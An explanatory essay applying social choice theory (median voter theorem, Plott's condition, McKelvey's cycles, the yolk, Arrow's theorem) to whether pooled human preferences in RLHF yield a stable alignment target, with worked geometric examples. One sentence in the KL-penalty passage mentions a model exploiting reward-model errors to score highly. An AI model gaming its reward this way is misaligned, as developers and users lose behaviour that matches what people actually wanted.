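# Can combining many people's preferences give an AI a stable target?

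## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI language models shape their behaviour partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, pooling the choices, and training the model to produce more of what people chose. The *alignment target* is the pattern of behaviour a developer intends this training to produce. If people broadly agree, the target is fairly easy to describe. If they disagree, the developer still has to derive one target from their conflicting choices, and it is not obvious that any single pattern of behaviour fits them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with human participants on four behavioural traits and found that most models matched people better where people agreed with one another. It treats the ideal behaviour under genuine disagreement as an open question.

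Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. One branch, the spatial theory of voting, grew out of Duncan Black's work on committees in the 1940s. It represents options as points in a geometric space, with each person's favourite at some point in that space. Its most famous result, Black's median voter theorem, shows that a stable choice exists when the options lie along a single line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. In that case, the middle person's favourite cannot lose a majority vote to any other option. When people disagree along more than one dimension, however, every option can usually lose a majority vote to some other option. Whether these results apply to AI models depends on how training uses people's comparisons.

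### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and use examples of good answers to teach it to answer questions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to build a *reward model*, a function that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they score many of the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

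In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer briskly advises practice, sleep and less overthinking, while the other sympathises first and then suggests a single practice run. Neither is wrong, and raters can reasonably differ. Many rating forms also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard this rating before they fit the reward model, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Most raters for the leading models are professionals following written instructions, and Lambert leaves open whether their choices reflect their own values or the instructions.

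To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance of a choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in this form, where r(y) is the score of answer y:

probability that a rater prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses one set of scores for all raters, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If 73 of 100 raters choose y, the fitted gap is one point whether all 100 lean mildly towards y and would choose it 73% of the time,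 or 73 are firmly for y and 27 firmly against. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) object in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that developers deploy models trained this way to users with diverse preferences, so it is unclear whether the method satisfies users even on average.

The last step needs a brake. A model trained only to score highly may find answers that exploit errors in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so developers subtract a *KL penalty* for moving far from the model they started with:

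objective = average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is a number the developer picks. With the scores held fixed, this objective has exactly one optimum, found by multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends at 73% when β = 1 and above 99.99% when β = 0.1. The same opinions among raters can therefore produce a moderate preference or near-certainty, depending on β.

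One variant of RLHF, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. In another, constitutional AI, a model makes the comparisons by applying written principles. This moves the disagreement to the principles, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that someone must still decide who has a say in them. RLHF is now only one stage of training. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, and often omits the KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on RLHF, lists several training recipes from 2026 that drop the penalty altogether, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

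### Behaviour as a space

A *behaviour space* is a geometric space in which each point is one way a model could behave and each axis is one respect in which behaviour can vary. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), for example, placed models on the four axes of a political questionnaire and found that changes in framing moved them far less on the diplomatic axis than on the economic, government and society axes. Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) uses a finer-grained space, in which each point is one prompt together with one answer. This difference matters because an alignment target covers the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas a rater sees two answers at a time.

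Two axes are enough for most of what follows. The horizontal axis measures how readily a model refuses risky requests, and the vertical axis measures how bluntly it gives opinions. A person's *ideal point* is the point they like best. Ana's is (0,0), because she wants a model that seldom refuses and gives its opinions gently. Ben, at (8,0), wants a model that is just as gentle but refuses much more readily. Chloe, at (0,6), wants few refusals and blunt opinions. Given any two points, each person prefers the one nearer their ideal. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls such preferences Euclidean. They are convenient but restrictive, because they assume that a unit of refusal matters as much as a unit of bluntness to everyone.

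A *directional preference* is the direction in which a person would like the model's behaviour to move from where it is now. Mathematically, it is the gradient of the person's utility, the direction in which their satisfaction rises fastest. For Euclidean preferences, it points straight at the person's ideal point. If the model is now at (2,2), Ben mainly wants more refusal, Chloe mainly wants more bluntness, and Ana wants less of both. When raters compare two similar answers, their choices reveal some information about these directions but very little about where each person would want the movement to stop.

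Under majority rule, one point beats another if more people prefer it. The remaining definitions build on that:

- A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote.
- A *majority cycle* is a case in which majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.
- The *core* is the set of points that no other point beats under the voting rule in use. It can be empty.
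- The *Pareto set* contains the points from which no move would make someone better off and no one worse off.

For people with Euclidean preferences, the Pareto set is the shape enclosed by their ideal points, here the triangle with Ana, Ben and Chloe at its corners. The point (8,6), which represents a model that refuses often and bluntly, lies outside it. Moving from there to (4,3) brings the model closer to all three people, from 10 units away to 5 for Ana, from 6 to 5 for Ben, and from 8 to 5 for Chloe. Any move from a point inside the triangle takes the model farther from at least one person. If a change required everyone's consent, the whole triangle would be the core. Under majority rule, two people can overrule the third, so the core contains far fewer points.

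The three candidate behaviours are P = (0,2), Q = (4.5,0) and R = (2,4.5). Pythagoras's theorem gives each person's distance to each behaviour. Ben's distance to R, for instance, is √(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5.

| | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0,0) | 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.92 | P, Q, R |
| Ben (8,0) | 8.25 | 3.50 | 7.50 | Q, R, P |
| Chloe (0,6) | 4.00 | 7.50 | 2.50 | R, P, Q |

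Ana and Chloe prefer P to Q, Ana and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer R to P. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. All three options lie on the edges of the triangle, inside the Pareto set, so there is no alternative to any of them that everyone would prefer. But whichever option a developer adopts, two of the three people would rather have one of the others.

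### Four meanings of "stable"

The question whether a target is stable has at least four readings, and the answers can differ.

In voting theory, an option is stable if no majority would replace it. The set of stable options is called the core, and P, Q and R are all outside it.

An engineer may instead mean a resting point, where further training no longer changes the model. This is a much weaker requirement. A reward model fitted to the votes above, with each pair compared equally often, gives all three behaviours the same score, because each wins two votes out of three against one rival and one out of three against the other. Training with a KL penalty then leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. The model is at a resting point, even though a majority would replace any of the three behaviours with another.

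Resting points also depend on engineering choices unrelated to anyone's preferences. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies several models that each train on their own preference data while observing one another. In one worked case, one model's data strongly favour a first answer and the other two models' data mildly favour a second. The models stay close to the group's current behaviour as they train, and they compare new answers with a baseline. If the baseline is fixed, all three settle on the first answer, because the size of a preference counts. If the baseline follows the group's current behaviour, they settle on the second, because a preference then counts only through the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed one. Vojnović remarks that nobody in such a system writes down the rule that combines the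 preferences.

Stability can also mean robustness, in that small changes in the compared answers, the axes or the raters should not change the result much. The cycle is fragile in this sense. If Ana's ideal point moves half a unit towards bluntness, to (0,0.5), she prefers R to Q, and R beats both of its rivals. If her ideal point stays where it was but a unit of bluntness counts twice as much as a unit of refusal, Ben prefers P to R, and P beats both of its rivals. Reward models have a similar weakness. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of an answer to the set that raters compare can shift the scores.

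On the last reading, a procedure is stable if it is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote first between Q and R and then put the winner against P. If everyone votes sincerely, Q beats R and then loses to P, which is Ben's least favourite. If Ben pretends to prefer R to Q, R goes through and beats P, and Ben is better off. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can shape the outcome through the labels and comparisons they supply. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the output is a scoring function instead of a single winner. That seems right for one paid rater among thousands, but it is less reassuring about an organised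 group.

### The argument that there is no stable target

The case against a stable target can be laid out as five premises:

1. People disagree about how AI models should behave, and they disagree along several dimensions.
2. When they do, almost surely no point in the behaviour space is unbeaten under majority rule.
3. When no point is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from anywhere to anywhere.
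4. Training on people's pooled preferences resembles such a series of votes.
5. So whoever chooses the comparisons chooses the result.

If all five hold, "what people want from the model" does not specify a target, and the developer's choice of comparisons determines the target, although the public's preferences appear to.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. How people disagree is an empirical question. Raters may disagree about a dozen features of an answer and still fall roughly along one underlying scale, in which case the problem need not arise. The claims about unbeaten points and chains of votes are mathematical, and the open question is how much they imply in practice. "Almost surely" means that an unbeaten point exists only if the ideal points balance one another in a way that a slight shift would destroy. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority votes can lead anywhere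 when there is no unbeaten point, though Miller argues that "chaos", the word many writers use for this result, may be an exaggeration.

The comparison between training and voting is the most doubtful part. Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of options, voters who rank all of them, and a single winner. In RLHF, as Dai and Fleisig set out, the possible answers are unlimited, each rater sees a handful, and the product is a function that must score answers nobody has rated. More basically, a reward model gives every answer one number, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle. If P scores above Q and Q above R, then P scores above R, even though the raters' majority preferences may form a cycle. Anyone who wants to apply the voting results to AI training has to explain what happens to the instability once a reward model has removed the cycle.

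The conclusion about control might hold even if the analogy with voting fails. In the small example, when sincere votes are taken one after another, whichever of P, Q and R enters last wins, so the person who sets the order picks the winner, as the argument predicts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves a far more general result: with three or more dimensions, a person who can choose each proposal as the voting unfolds can nearly always obtain their ideal point or come very close to it. A developer who runs no votes can still have a different kind of influence, because a reward model in effect ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to the alternatives shown, and the developer decides what to show. The choice of raters also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that if one reward model learns from the pooled labels of an unrepresentative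 group of contractors, the trained model follows an implicit rule for combining those labels rather than society's preferences.

### Arrow's theorem and RLHF

Writers on AI alignment more often cite a different result, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Conitzer and colleagues list the conditions Arrow set. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, and the collective ranking must be complete and transitive, which rules out cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B may depend only on how individuals order A and B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always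 prevail.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule and assumes nothing about the shape of preferences, but it shows only that each non-dictatorial rule breaks a condition for some set of rankings, and those rankings might never occur. The spatial theorems cover only particular rules, mainly majority rule, and preferences with a geometric structure, but they show that failure is normal in those cases.

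The usual response to Arrow's theorem is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which allows many workable rules, but these rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the majorities form a cycle and three respected voting methods each put a different option first. Giving up independence also makes the result less robust, because the order of two answers may then depend on which other answers are in the comparison.

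Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating raters as voters who rank stretches of conversation. Mishra concluded that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems for everyone through a democratic process, and that a model trained this way will always violate some users' private ethical preferences. The second conclusion draws on Amartya Sen's related result that individual rights can conflict with the principle that a unanimous preference should prevail. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule and build models for specific groups of users.

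The recommendation to disclose is better supported than the impossibility claim. Arrow's theorem shows that the designers of democratic training must decide which condition to relax, not that such training is impossible. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer from the theorem that direct public input is untenable. The properties a rule needs depend on the decision being made. Mishra's argument also adopts Arrow's requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings, but people's actual preferences about AI models may be much more orderly. For example, if the options could be placed along a single line and each person liked options less the further they were from a favourite point, majority rule among an odd number of people would satisfy Arrow's other conditions, including the one that rules out a dictator.

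## When one point can survive every majority vote

### One dimension

Suppose people disagree only about how readily a model should refuse risky requests, so every possible behaviour is a point on one line. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if, of any two options on the same side of their ideal point, they prefer the nearer one. Euclidean preferences are single-peaked, but so are lopsided ones, such as those of someone who would rather a model refuse slightly too little than slightly too much. By Black's median voter theorem, if everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, the middle ideal point is a Condorcet winner.

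To see why the middle ideal point beats every other option in a majority vote, let m be that point and y any option to its right. The person at m prefers m to y, and so does everyone whose ideal point is to the left of m, because m is nearer to them than y is. Together they form a majority, since m is in the middle. The same argument works in reverse for options to the left of m. If the ideal points are 1, 3 and 8, then 3 beats every other option, and it still does if the 8 changes to 80, even though the average rises from 4 to 28.

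Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. Suppose three options x, y and z, in that order from left to right, form a cycle. The middle option y must lose to one of its neighbours, say x. Everyone who prefers x to y has an ideal point to the left of y, so they also prefer y to z, and therefore x to z. A majority therefore prefers x to z, but the cycle requires z to beat x. Longer cycles are also impossible, because without ties every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

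If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the middle of three options on a line is nobody's last choice. In the cycle among P, Q and R, each behaviour is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the three along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

Miller shows that if the options lie on a line, each person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point, and the number of people is odd, then the majority prefers one option to another exactly when the median person does. Everyone else affects the result only by affecting where the median lies. With an even number of people, every point between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten, but no point beats all the others unless those two ideal points coincide. Requiring a larger majority would widen the range of unbeaten points.

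### Two dimensions

Black's theorem still holds along any straight line through a two-dimensional behaviour space. Each person has a favourite point on that line, and the median favourite beats every other point on it. But to survive every majority vote in the whole space, a point has to win on all of the infinitely many lines that pass through it.

A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the number of people is odd and their preferences are Euclidean, a point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. To see why, suppose a point x lies off some median line, and let f be the point on that line nearest to x. Everyone whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it is closer to f than to x. They are a majority, because fewer than half are on x's side, so f beats x. Now suppose every median line passes through x, and let y be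 any rival. One of those lines is at right angles to the direction from x to y. Everyone whose ideal point is on that line, or on the side away from y, is closer to x than to y. They are again a majority, so y cannot beat x.

Ana, Ben and Chloe fail this test. The line through any two of their ideal points is a median line, since the third ideal point is on one side and none are on the other, but no point lies on all three lines. For example, the compromise (2,2) loses to P at (0,2), which is closer to both Ana and Chloe.

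Charles Plott's 1967 condition describes how the ideal points must be arranged for all the median lines to meet. As a line turns about an unbeaten point x, a person changes sides whenever one end of the line passes their ideal point. The two sides stay balanced only if the other end passes someone else's ideal point at the same moment. So the people whose ideal points are not at x must form pairs, with each pair's ideal points on a straight line through x and on opposite sides of x. If the number of people is odd and no two share an ideal point, one person is left over, whose ideal point must be x.

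Two more people are enough to satisfy the condition. Dev's ideal point is (4,3), and Elif, who wants a model that refuses readily and speaks bluntly, is at (8,6). Dev is halfway between Ana and Elif and also between Ben and Chloe, so (4,3) is a Condorcet winner. If Elif moves one unit, to (8,7), the condition fails. The point (3.75, 3.3) is then closer to Ana, Chloe and Elif than (4,3) is, so it wins by three votes to two. No other point becomes a Condorcet winner. An unbeaten point would have to be someone's ideal point, and the other four ideal points are at the corners of the group, where a small step inwards brings the model closer to everyone else.

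Before Elif moves, the group's majority preferences are as consistent as one person's. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich proved in 1972 that under Plott's symmetry, majority preference is identical to the central voter's preference. Dev is the central voter here, and ranks R first, Q second and P third because they are 2.5, 3.04 and 4.12 away. The five people's votes give the same ranking, since R beats Q by three to two, Q beats P by three to two, and R beats P by four to one. Ana, Ben and Chloe would produce a cycle on their own, but adding Dev's and Elif's votes removes it without any of the three changing their preferences.

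### The condition in terms of directions

Plott's theorem also covers preferences that are not Euclidean. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it for a finite number of people with differentiable utility functions, at most one of whom has an ideal point at the point in question. That point can survive every small proposed change only if everyone else's gradients pair off in exactly opposite directions. Only the directions matter, so Elif could be at (12, 9) or (4.4, 3.3) and still balance Ana, because Elif's pull from (4, 3) would point the same way. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about utility, a point that survives every small change also survives every large one.

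McKelvey and colleagues extend the condition to populations large enough to describe with a continuous distribution. For any cone of directions starting at the candidate point, the share of people whose gradients lie in that cone must equal the share whose gradients lie in the opposite cone. A population with a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution meets this condition at its centre, but the researchers expect equilibria to be as rare in large populations as in small ones.

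The limit of one ideal point at the candidate point is essential. Suppose two more people have their ideal points at (2,2), inside the triangle formed by Ana, Ben and Chloe. Any move from there appeals to at most two of those three and to neither of the two at (2,2), so it never wins three votes out of five. The point is unbeaten even though the ideal points aren't symmetric around it, and it stays unbeaten if Ana, Ben or Chloe shifts slightly. But if one of the two people at (2,2) shifts by any distance, some move wins a majority.

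### A direction that no other direction beats

Where no point is stable, people may still agree on which way to go. Matthews (1978), in *Directional and Static Equilibrium in Social Decision Processes*, studied groups that can change the status quo only gradually, so they choose a direction at each moment. Of two directions, each person prefers the one closer in angle to their own preferred direction. The *directional core* at a point is the set of directions that no majority would exchange for another. It differs from a directional equilibrium, which is a point where equal pulls cancel out.

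For Euclidean preferences and majority rule, a direction passes Matthews's test if no line through the current point has more than half of the ideal points on the side away from that direction. Suppose only Ana, Ben and Chloe are voting and the model is at (8,6), outside the triangle formed by their ideal points. The direction towards Ana passes, because Ben is on one side of it and Chloe is on the other. Ana and Chloe would object to veering towards Ben, and Ana and Ben would object to veering towards Chloe. The model therefore has an unbeaten direction even though the space has no unbeaten point. It can follow that direction as far as (4,3), on the edge of the triangle. Inside the triangle no direction passes, because two of the three voters would rather turn from any direction proposed.

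This is an instance of a general result. Matthews assumes Euclidean preferences and a status quo that keeps moving in unbeaten directions wherever they exist. If a core point exists, the direction towards it is unbeaten from everywhere, and Matthews proves that the status quo converges to the core. If the core is empty, he proves that it enters the region where no direction is unbeaten, and majority cycles there occur among points arbitrarily close to the status quo. AI training also changes behaviour in small steps, but in standard RLHF nobody votes on directions.

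A third dimension makes unbeaten directions much rarer. Suppose the third axis measures the length of answers, the model writes long ones, all three people want short ones, and the model is at (2,2) on the other two axes. Any way of shortening the answers loses to another that also shifts the model towards two of the three people. For a direction to be unbeaten in an odd group with one person straight ahead, the others must pair off so that each pair straddles that direction within a single plane. In two dimensions everyone is already in the same plane, but in three this takes a coincidence. Matthews cites Norman Schofield's proof that, for typical preferences in three dimensions, points with no unbeaten direction lie arbitrarily close to every point. For an even group of more than two people, the same holds from four dimensions upwards.

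### How rare a core is

A core "almost never" exists in the sense that the combinations of ideal points that produce one form a *set of measure zero*. For example, six numbers, two coordinates per person, specify the ideal points of three people in a plane. The three have a core only if their ideal points lie on one straight line, which imposes an equation on the six numbers. The combinations that satisfy this equation have no volume in the space of all combinations, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If the ideal points were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of a core would be zero, even though one is possible.

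How rare a core is depends on the number of dimensions and on whether the number of people is odd or even. The table assumes Euclidean preferences, simple majority rule and at least three people.

| Dimensions | Odd number of people | Even number of people |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always a core | Always a core |
| Two | Probability zero | Certain with four people, then falling quickly towards zero |
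| Three or more | Probability zero | Probability zero |

The exception for even numbers in two dimensions arises because a tied vote changes nothing. Four people always have a core. If one person's ideal point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is unbeaten. Otherwise the four ideal points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the point where its diagonals cross is unbeaten. Without Dev, the remaining four people still have a core at (4,3). If Elif then moves to (8,7), the core shifts to about (3.69, 3.23), whereas with five people it vanished.

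Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, showed that in an even-sized group of six or more, an unbeaten point that was nobody's ideal point would need at least three lines, each joining two people's ideal points, to cross at a single spot, which has probability zero. So any unbeaten point must be someone's ideal point. As a line turns about that point, its two ends must take turns passing the other people's ideal points, because two successive passes by the same end would leave more than half of the group on one side. Five people at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth at its centre satisfy this condition, and still do after everyone moves slightly.

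But strict alternation soon becomes improbable. If the group has 2m people, drawn independently from any distribution that gives no single line a positive probability, Tovey's argument limits the chance of a core to

2 × m! / m^m

where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. The limit is 44% for six people, 19% for eight, 3% for twelve and 0.07% for twenty. The difference between odd and even therefore matters for a small committee and hardly at all for the large groups of raters whose choices train AI models. If such groups disagree along two or more dimensions, the premise that almost surely no point is unbeaten stands as a piece of mathematics.

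It is less certain how much this matters in practice, because every improvement counts, however tiny. When Elif moves to (8,7), a majority against (4,3) has to include both Ana and Elif, since Ben and Chloe pull in opposite directions and Dev is already content. The distance between Ana and Elif limits how much any move can help them both. No move brings the outcome more than 0.014 units closer to each of them, and both start at least 5 units away. If people ignored gains of less than 0.02, (4,3) would survive every majority vote.

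Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose voters support a change only if it improves on the status quo by more than some fixed amount, however small, and that they come from a *centred* distribution, in which any line (or plane, in more dimensions) that misses the centre has less than half of the population on the side away from the centre. Then the probability that a stable point exists approaches one as the population grows, in any number of dimensions. Similar results hold if voters cannot perceive small differences, if the status quo starts with some guaranteed votes, or if only a discrete set of proposals is possible. Tovey doubts that real populations are perfectly centred, but shows that a larger threshold can make up for a population that is off centre. Raters who see no difference between two nearly identical answers fit the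 threshold assumption well, but a rating form that forces them to pick one would hide their indifference.

Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, weaken a different assumption. Someone with Euclidean preferences welcomes any small enough step within 90 degrees of their preferred direction. Crès and Tvede let people be more selective and measure the angle across which their strictly preferred moves spread. A majority equilibrium exists if this angle is below a limit, which is 60 degrees in two dimensions and at least 45 degrees in any number of dimensions. A rater who accepts more refusal only if the tone also stays gentle is selective in this way, but whether most raters are is an empirical question.

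### Reaching the core

A core point is of little use if the group cannot reach it by majority vote. An odd-numbered group can always reach it, because the core point is a Condorcet winner and beats any status quo in a single vote. With an even number of people, the core point may only tie. For example, with Elif back at (8,6), a vote among Ana, Ben, Chloe and Elif between the core point (4,3) and (4,2) ends two to two, since Ana and Ben prefer (4,2), so a group that starts at (4,2) would stay there.

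Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that from any starting point, some finite series of majority votes leads to the core, provided people vote sincerely. The result holds for an even number of people, at least four, with Euclidean preferences and no three ideal points in a line. The core must also be a single point inside the space of options and nobody's ideal point. In the example, one intermediate stop is enough to get from (4,2) to the core at (4,3). The point (3.6, 2.5) beats (4,2) with the votes of Ana, Chloe and Elif, and (4,3) then beats (3.6, 2.5) with the votes of Ben, Chloe and Elif.

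The proof uses the pairs in Plott's condition. A step straight towards the line joining two paired people brings both of them closer. The other people are balanced on either side of the line, so enough of them also gain to make a majority. A step that crosses the line and stops just short of the mirror image of its starting point also wins a majority. Repeating such steps across two different lines moves the group around the core until it reaches a point that the core beats in a majority vote. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will propose these steps, but once the group reaches the core, no majority will vote to leave it.

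## Majority cycles and how far they can lead

A group that has a core can reach it by majority vote and stay there. Without a core, some majority always prefers another option, and Richard McKelvey proved that the resulting series of votes can lead almost anywhere. This matters to a developer because, if the votes only cycled among a few similar compromises, the developer could pick any of them without disappointing anyone much.

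### McKelvey's theorems

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions and majority votes between two options, with each voter sincerely backing the option nearer their ideal point. If every point loses to some other point, then a finite chain of votes leads from any point x to any other point y, with each option beating the one before it. Another chain leads from y back to x, so any two points in the space lie on a common majority cycle.

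*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the Euclidean assumption. It assumes only that people have continuous utility functions and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. It reaches the slightly weaker conclusion that a chain of majority votes connects almost any two points. Cycles fail to fill the space only if preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions along the boundary of the region the cycles occupy. Similar results hold for every rule under which, whenever a group cannot win, the people outside it together can, such as weighted voting without ties.

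The 1979 theorem also undermines the obvious fix of treating all the options in a cycle as tied and choosing from the top group. If virtually every option belongs to the same cycle, the top group excludes almost nothing and even includes options that everyone likes less than some alternative.

### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line (in three dimensions, the smallest ball that touches every median plane). When all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk shrinks to that point, which is the core. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the median lines are the three sides of their triangle, extended in both directions, and every line that enters the triangle through a corner. Their yolk is the circle that touches all three sides from inside the triangle, with its centre at (2,2) and a radius of 2.

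Suppose the model starts at that centre and the three people vote on three proposals in turn. The table gives the model's distance from each person's ideal point and from the yolk's centre.

| Model's position | Ana (0,0) | Ben (8,0) | Chloe (0,6) | Yolk's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, 2) | 2.83 | 6.32 | 4.47 | 0 |
| After vote 1: (4.28, 5.04) | 6.61 | 6.26 | 4.39 | 3.80 |
| After vote 2: (−4.1, 5.04) | 6.50 | 13.11 | 4.21 | 6.82 |
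| After vote 3: (−4.1, −4.9) | 6.39 | 13.05 | 11.65 | 9.21 |

Ben and Chloe win the first vote, Ana and Chloe the second, and Ana and Ben the third. Yet the model ends up more than twice as far from what each of them wants as it was at the start. It now refuses even less than Ana and Chloe want, and it states its opinions more timidly than anyone wants. Majority voting doesn't account for the size of gains and losses, so each change passes even though it brings the model only 0.05 to 0.18 units closer to the winners and moves it 3.8 to 7.4 units further from the loser.

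All three would now prefer to return to (2,2), which closes the cycle. But a single vote can instead take the model from (−4.1, −4.9) to Ana's, Ben's or Chloe's ideal point, since each of these beats it.

### Why the chain never runs out

Each winning proposal on the path lies near the reflection of the point it defeats. The reflection of (2,2) in the line through Ben and Chloe is (4.4, 5.2), which is as far from each of them as (2,2) is. The proposal that beats (2,2) is slightly closer to the line than this reflection, so both prefer it. The other two votes use the Ana–Chloe and Ana–Ben lines in the same way.

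Miller builds a general proof for an odd number of people on this idea. Take any point x and a median line that just touches the yolk, with x and the yolk's centre on the same side. Everyone whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it prefers a point just short of x's reflection to x itself, and they are a majority. If r is the yolk's radius and h is the distance from x to the line, the reflection is farther from the centre than x is:

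squared distance after = squared distance before + 4rh

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The move is at right angles to the line, and measured in that direction, the model's distance from the centre grows from the difference between h and r to their sum.

A suitable line always exists. At least three median lines just touch the yolk, since otherwise a smaller circle would do, and they form a triangle around it. Wherever x is, it lies on the same side as the centre of at least one of these lines, and at least r from that line. Each vote can therefore add nearly 4r² to the squared distance from the centre, and this gain doesn't shrink as x moves outward. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, 4r² is 16.

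The chain reaches a chosen target by first moving outwards until the model is more than 2r farther from the centre than the target is. The target then wins a direct vote, because no point can beat another that is more than 2r closer to the centre.

### How far one vote can reach

The proof needs only a yolk with a radius above zero, so it applies after even a slight disturbance to perfect order. However, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) showed in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that majority rule moves from order to chaos gradually, depending on the size of the yolk.

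A winning proposal can never lie beyond the current point's reflection in the median line at right angles to the move, and that line passes within r of the centre. So if a vote moves the model a distance s, from d units away from the centre to D units away, then

D² − d² ≤ 2rs

The move cannot be longer than d + D, so D − d is at most 2r. One vote therefore takes the model at most 2r farther out, and k votes at most 2kr. The three votes above reached 9.21 units, and the limit was 12.

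The inequality also limits how directly the model can move away from the centre. If it starts at the centre, it must travel at least D²/2r in total to end D units away. For the three-vote path, that minimum is 21.2 units, and the model travelled 22.1, in jumps of 3.8, 8.4 and 9.9. Feld and colleagues describe efficient outward paths in general as bouncing back and forth across the space with increasing amplitude.

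The five-person group from the previous section has a much smaller yolk, with a radius of only about 0.19. With Dev at (4,3) and Elif at (8,7), the group has no core, so McKelvey's theorem applies. But starting from the yolk's centre, the group would need at least 25 votes and 225 units of travel to end 9.21 units away.

Moving inwards is far easier. Feld and colleagues prove that one vote can bring the model inside the yolk from any point outside it, and that two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the current one. Both results hold for a yolk of any size.

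*Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) relates the yolk's radius to how precisely a planner knows people's ideal points. In its model, the planner knows each point only to within some margin of error, and makes a change only if the same majority would support it wherever within that margin their ideal points lie. Some option survives every challenge exactly when the margin is at least the yolk's radius. When the margin equals the radius, that option is the yolk's centre. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the margin would have to be at least 2 units, a quarter of the distance between Ana and Ben. For the group of five, a margin of 0.19 would be enough, and ratings of AI answers could easily be that imprecise.

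The reluctance to act on tiny gains, discussed in the previous section, works in a similar way. If people support a proposal only when it brings the model more than 2r closer to them, every successful proposal also brings it closer to the yolk's centre, so no cycle is possible.

### The uncovered set

A single cycle can include every point, so membership in a cycle does not separate reasonable outcomes from absurd ones. Membership in the *uncovered set* is a stricter test that does this better. One point *covers* another if it beats that point and everything that point beats. The uncovered set contains the points that no other point covers. Each of them can beat any other point directly or through one intermediate point.

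For example, the point (2,2) covers Ben's ideal point, (8,0). Ana and Chloe prefer (2,2) to (8,0), so it wins a majority vote, and anything that beats (2,2) also beats (8,0). A group considering (8,0) would therefore have a strong reason to prefer (2,2), even though (2,2) can lose to other options.

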